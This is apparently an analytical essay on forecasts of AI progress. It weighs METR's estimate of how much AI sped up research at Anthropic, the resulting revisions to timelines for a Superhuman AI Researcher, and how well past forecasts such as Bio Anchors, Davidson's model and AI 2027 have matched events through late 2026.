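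Anthropic said it redacted confidential information to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even that evidence was not decisive. Outsiders can therefore check the calculation from test scores fairly well, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust.

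Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators. The agreement is some evidence that METR understood the data, although both estimates depend on the same company's records.

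### A speedup the model had almost ruled out

To compare METR's result with the model, Lifland and colleagues needed to know how much of the speedup AI had caused. They estimated that AI had made AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been at historical rates. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's contribution alone would make the pace 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72, times the old one.

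Their August forecasts had given this very little chance. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 4% of simulations had AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates the group often uses, had also expected a smaller speedup, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, during the year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already put the figure at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report.

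Kwa's model would have been further off. With the mid-range values used above, AI would have been speeding up overall progress by only about 12% in November 2026. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast with computing on its old trend, software would have to improve 2.1 times as fast. With an α of 0.21, that would require 35 times as much labour, or automating 97% of research tasks. Even at the top of Kwa's range for labour's importance, about 88% of tasks would have to be automated. In August, AI was completing 26% of research and development work at Anthropic with only high-level supervision.

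These figures are hard to reconcile. Labour may matter far more than Kwa assumed, or AI may help a great deal with work it cannot complete alone. Something other than AI labour may also have contributed, or METR's estimate may be too high. With the all-developer figure of 1.4 and the same 80% share, the AI-caused speedup would be 1.32, only slightly above what Greenblatt expected.

### The revised dates

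Lifland and colleagues responded with several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of their model. These are their dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
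| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method gives July with central values and September when it allows for uncertainty in them. Each new point on the capability index now seems to add more uplift than the one before, and the second method extends that change in a straight line. It gives December if employees' reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, because the whole speedup must then have happened within twelve months.

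Most of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates may be too late. But they all rely heavily on recent data from Anthropic. If the speedup is smaller than Anthropic's test scores or employees suggest, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. The clustering around 2027 is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the five methods were independent.

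Each simulated history uses different inputs, and filtering keeps only the histories that match METR's estimate. In the typical surviving history, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. Full automation was then close, and the feedback from automation shortened the remaining time.

The surviving histories also tend to accelerate suddenly. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates became later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the excess over 1 doubled about every 3.3 months, which is fast, but slower than in most histories that matched November alone.

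This procedure assumes that the model is right and only its inputs were wrong, which is doubtful after a result this unlikely. Suppose someone was 80% sure of the model, and thought a speedup this large had a 50% chance if the model was missing something important. The model gave the result a 4% chance, so after seeing it, that person should be only 24% sure of the model. February 2027 is therefore the least trustworthy of the dates, even though the filtered model includes more of the relevant causes than any of the extrapolations. The authors seem to have made some allowance for this, since they forecast only that the milestone will probably arrive in 2027.

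They considered whether different inputs or changes to the model's structure could explain the miss, but reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations is that AI close to the Automated Coder level helps with coding more than the model assumed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also mentions stronger coding uplift than expected, along with better performance at research. If AI coding helps more than the model assumed, less research taste is needed to explain the present speedup and the second stage still lies ahead, but if AI already has good taste, part of the second stage is complete.

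### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Karthik Tadepalli wrote a largely supportive explanation of METR's report, then changed his mind. His *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) points out that METR ruled out training computing as the main cause but not computing for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers, so computing for experiments has probably grown faster than usual. In Greenblatt's model, if it grew at twice the usual rate, that alone would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24.

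Tadepalli also doubts the reported uplift. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, employees used emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and the figure reached 12 in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra and Tadepalli had both used the figure to show that AI could account for the whole acceleration. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

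Tadepalli shows why even a sevenfold speedup is hard to believe by converting it into an equivalent increase in staff. If a team's speed rises with the square root of its size, working seven times as fast is equivalent to having 49 times as many people. A company should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

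OpenAI's question is better than polling people for a multiple because it makes them say what they would give up. But the answer measures the gain over GPT-5.2, which already helped with research, so the full uplift must be larger. The answer also comes from a different company. Tadepalli calculates that uplifts of this size would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.10 to 1.12 and expects the true effect to be somewhat higher. Multiplying 1.12 by the 1.24 from extra experiment computing gives 1.39, which matches METR's figure for all developers but is well below 1.9.

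The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic's may also have come from large-scale reasoning training, which would have taken effect a year later.

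This explanation fits METR's view that something other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It makes AI less likely to have caused 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, unless help from AI grew just as the boost from reasoning training faded.

Google DeepMind's progress is harder to interpret. Tadepalli notes that its Gemini models were far behind in the spring of 2026 and had roughly caught up by November, even though the company's figures for automated research are closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. If AI assistance had become the main source of progress, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. But the comparison covers only released models, and Anthropic's lead may be larger among unreleased ones.

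The disagreement affects the later stages of the forecast most. Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computers. If extra computing for experiments caused much of the speedup, the speedup is weak evidence of what AI researchers could achieve once computing stopped growing. Tadepalli adds that the report covers only AI research on well-specified tasks. It provides no evidence about the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that matches top experts in everything else, which may require slow data collection in fields such as medicine or engineering. The AI Futures Model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for that step would be uncertain even if METR's estimate were exactly right.

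## How the forecasts have fared

Most milestones in AI timelines haven't happened yet, so nobody can check their forecast dates. But forecasters also make predictions about the years leading up to those milestones, and enough of those years have passed to give an early idea of whose methods work.

### Scoring a forecast before its date

Predictions about test scores and revenue are the easiest to check. They help in judging a forecast of advanced AI only if scores and revenue track progress toward it. A forecaster can predict next year's scores correctly and still misjudge how high a score AI needs before it can replace researchers.

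When a forecaster states a probability, a scorer can measure how far it was from the outcome. A common measure is

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) took part in a forecasting tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The superforecasters' score on this question is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, whereas a guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. A single event proves little,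 since things with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, so scorers need many questions whose answers do not all depend on the same cause.

Researchers can sometimes detect overconfidence in forecasts before anyone knows the result. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the result. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at least half of them had to be wrong, whatever the result.

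A scenario such as *AI 2027* gives a sequence of dated events, so scorers can estimate how fast real events are unfolding relative to the scenario. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its rapid takeoff begins 21 months later, in January 2027. If real events unfold at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff should begin after 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, in late 2027. By the same arithmetic, it should end in mid-2029 instead of December 2027. These dates assume that the pace so far will continue.

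### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the following 18 months. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Only AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, though not by much. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

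Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
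| Time horizon at 80% success | Most: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical panelist was further off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high. Like most forecasters, Todd correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

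Todd gives two main reasons for predicting slower progress than occurred. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also underrated small gains on low test scores, since going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

### Checking the comparison against the original studies

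The time-horizon forecasts fared slightly better than Todd's account suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. METR then published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which passed only the public's median. But the panel made these forecasts between 20 April and 11 May, starting from a horizon of 1.5 hours. The forecasters expected the horizon to roughly double in eight months, and one model doubled it before the survey closed.

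The 2022 tournament supports Todd's ranking of superforecasters below experts, but the evidence comes from only a few questions. On the olympiad and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given the results AI later achieved an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million, so superforecasters don't underestimate every technology. By spring 2026, they were no longer the more cautious group on AI. They expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2028, and experts expected this by 2030.

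Todd's "almost everyone" leaves out people who follow AI closely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 of them, whom the website AI Digest had recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. These were their forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
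| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group's forecasts of test scores were close to right on average. Its success on FrontierMath came partly from timing, because some people answered after OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Still, the group expected a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd later forecast for the end of 2026.

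The forecast was furthest off on revenue. The organizers had supplied an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even a forecaster who tripled the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

Surveys of AI researchers have a mixed record. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged seven years later that their forecasts had been about right overall. Researchers' forecasts for human-level AI have been much less stable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, and their median date was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The answers also depend on who responds and how the question describes the milestone, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting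 and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Such unstable forecasts are weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive, even if researchers can judge nearer and more specific milestones well.

### The surprise in mathematics

Todd's most striking example is a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, about 28 years before that date. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms how many researchers responded to the survey and that they had published at leading conferences.

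Other groups came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 10% by 2027. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81% for 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30%. Todd's own forecast was 7% by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to predict such a result.

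The wording of the question matters here too. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish its proof. It can therefore stay open for years after AI has found the proof, so some of the gap between 2035 and 2026 may be the wait for publication.

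A 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened. The case against the forecasters is stronger because they also underestimated how well AI would do on the olympiad and FrontierMath. But the same improvement in mathematical reasoning produced all three results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to three separate ones.

Progress elsewhere was less surprising. In January 2026 Cotra picked an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI an 80% chance of doing each easier task and a 20% chance of doing each harder one by the end of the year. Those probabilities imply that AI would do about five of the ten. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives Cotra's scores as of mid-August. AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old might and solved every problem at that summer's olympiad. It had probably also made a simple visual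 novel, and it had produced publishable mathematics, though perhaps it could not write the paper unaided. AI had therefore done about four of the tasks, with more than four months left. No AI had planned a wedding, and Cotra could not find a clear case of one organizing a child's birthday party. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but noted that clearly defined tasks are easier for AI than most work.

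### Forecasts that came too early

The record also includes confident predictions that failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five settled forecasts by September 2026. The success was Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. These four failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023.
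- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by then.

The site covers only 11 forecasts, chosen for their prominence, so its 20% figure is weak evidence about forecasters in general. But it does allow a rough check of Todd's rule for company leaders. Amodei's prediction fits fairly well, at least inside Anthropic, where AI was writing more than 80% of approved code by May 2026. Musk's does not, because the best models still fail some debugging tasks that experienced people can solve.

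Anthropic officially predicted that extremely capable AI would arrive by early 2027, a date that is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has done better so far on its intermediate claims. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) found three of its major predictions on track, four unsettled and one clearly wrong, namely that open-source models would fade.

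### Cotra's and Davidson's models with later inputs

Cotra's 2020 median forecast of about 2050 now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mainly to one input, the growth of software efficiency, rather than to the model's structure. Cotra expected efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it has roughly tripled every year. Cotra's estimates of spending on computing and the fall in computing prices were close.

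The effect on the date is easy to calculate. Suppose AI needed a trillion times as much effective compute as in 2020, roughly the increase in Cotra's model.

| Inputs | Growth of effective compute | Time to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra expected | 3.6-fold a year | 22 years |
| Only software growth corrected | 8.3-fold a year | 13 years |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7-fold a year | 12 years |

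Correcting the software input alone removes nine of the ten years' difference. Cotra had warned that this part of the model had the least research behind it.

The structure of Cotra's model has held up better. Progress has come from more computing and better software, as she assumed, without the fundamental change in methods that Yudkowsky expected to upset the calculation. But the model used single values instead of ranges for its main growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI evaluator Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, argued that this made the forecast too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive as early as forecasters now typically expect.

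*Contra Alexander's half-defence of Bio Anchors* places the error elsewhere. On this view, the hard part was estimating how much computing AGI requires, and Cotra's method got that badly wrong. A 2025 rerun of Davidson's model, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, lends this some support because it changed the growth rates and the requirement separately:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
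|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement comes from assuming that the AI of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research. In Davidson's model, this cuts the effective compute needed for full automation about 5,000-fold. That makes the forecast date eight years earlier, while faster growth makes it between five and six years earlier. After allowing for a slowdown in spending and hiring, and testing other assumptions, the rerun's final estimate was about 2030.

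The evidence is good that the old growth rates were too low, but these corrections don't show that the models are now right. Nobody knows the true requirement, the 2.5% is a rough estimate, and the date of 2030 is still a forecast.

### *AI 2027* against events

The scenario's authors graded it in February 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and found that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the figure at 70% to 90%. Some of the comparisons are:

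| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

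The overall percentage depends on how the authors combine the predictions. In February they averaged over categories such as revenue and computing, which gave a lower figure than averaging over individual predictions (75%) or taking the median (84%). Those figures were higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing, which was mostly on schedule. In August the authors dropped the oldest predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted gain by then was 13 points and the actual gain was 2.5. Leaving out that miss would raise the average even if nothing had sped up, so the change from 65% to 70–90% is poor evidence of acceleration.

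Some grades also depend on the forecasters' later opinions. In February AI's speedup of software research was far behind schedule. The forecasters explained, in a reply to an assessment by the blog Second Thoughts, that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of where the speedup started. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The forecasters concluded from METR's November report that AI had made overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. If that is correct, software research was going about 2.1 times as fast and the scenario was right on this point. If Tadepalli's estimate of 1.12 is closer to the truth, software research was going about 1.2 times as fast and the scenario was badly wrong.

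The political and social predictions did worse. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies into one national project by mid-2026, but this has not happened. Americans' concern about AI also rose much less than predicted. The scenario has so far been a fairly good guide to the pace of the technology, but nearly all of its dramatic events are set in 2027.

### Extrapolation compared with process models

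Forecasts can be compared fairly only if they were made at the same time. People who extended METR's trend in 2025 had five more years of data than Cotra. In the 2022 tournament, everyone had the same information, and an algorithm that continued each trend did better than the individual forecasters. The group's median was much more accurate than its typical member but did not beat the algorithm. Most of the forecasters relied on judgment rather than formal models, and many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which suits extrapolation.

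Cotra's software estimate is a more direct test. It was based mainly on image recognition, where efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this to 1.3-fold because progress on narrow tests might overstate progress on harder problems. Extending the trend unchanged would have cut the 22 years in the example above to 18. That rate would also have been too slow, but closer to actual progress than Cotra's.

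Extrapolation underestimated progress when the trend steepened. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extended a doubling time of 170 days and projected that AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in 2029. With METR's latest doubling time, the same calculation gives the first half of 2028. Extending the older seven-month trend from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in spring 2025 gives about 12 hours for November 2026, while METR measured up to 27 hours on newer tasks. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that predictions for software engineering made in January 2026 already seemed much too conservative within two months.

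A process model could have predicted part of this. Cotra assumed steady growth in software and hardware, but Davidson linked both to research spending. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that spending in Davidson's model accelerates as AGI gets closer, which speeds up software progress. Davidson therefore had reason to expect the trend to steepen, even though the model's original inputs made everything happen too late. The model could not have predicted reasoning models, which started the faster trend on most of Epoch AI's measures.

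The 2025 rerun, which used current inputs, has a promising record, though it covers only a few predictions. Its author expected AI companies' revenue to grow three- to tenfold during 2025, and the three companies in Epoch AI's survey grew 4.8-fold. In the central scenario, AI would be able to automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026. By August, AI was completing 26% of research and development work at Anthropic with only high-level supervision, though the author's definition of automation may differ from Anthropic's. The author also expected mass layoffs in certain industries during 2026, but the effects on employment have been small so far.

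Process models should be most useful when growth in the inputs changes. The rerun assumes that growth in computing slows from 2025, because the current pace would become unaffordable after about 2030. Extending the trend in test scores alone would give no reason to expect a slowdown. There is little evidence so far, because companies keep the size of their training runs secret. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. That would fit a slowdown, but the guess was very uncertain.

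### One fast stretch of progress

Nearly all the recent scores come from the same period of rapid growth, which favours anyone who expected rapid growth, for whatever reason. Suppose one forecaster expects AI ability to double every four months and another expects it to double every eight. If it doubles every four months for the first 18 months, the first forecaster will be more accurate on every test in that period. If the doubling time then lengthens to 12 months for the next 18 months, ability will have doubled six times in three years. The first forecaster predicted nine doublings and the second predicted 4.5, so the second is closer over the full three years.

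The scorecards also overlap. Todd's comparison uses the expert panel's questions and the AI Futures Project's grades, and company revenue appears in almost every set of forecasts. Counting each correct prediction as separate evidence would greatly overstate how much the aggressive forecasters have proved. Hindsight also affects whose forecasts people remember. Schmidt's prediction about mathematics became famous because it came true, and nobody has a list of all the equally bold predictions from that year.

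Many of the scorers have a stake in the result. Todd and Cotra graded their own forecasts, and the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. Epoch AI co-wrote its review of the 2025 survey with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which ran the survey. All of them reported misses, and several chose the less flattering method, but they also decided which predictions to count.

Accuracy over a year or two may be of little help in judging forecasts for more distant dates. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, there was likewise almost no link between accuracy on the settled questions and views about risks later in the century. The tournament's next set of questions closes in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts put the chance at 9% and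 superforecasters at 1%.
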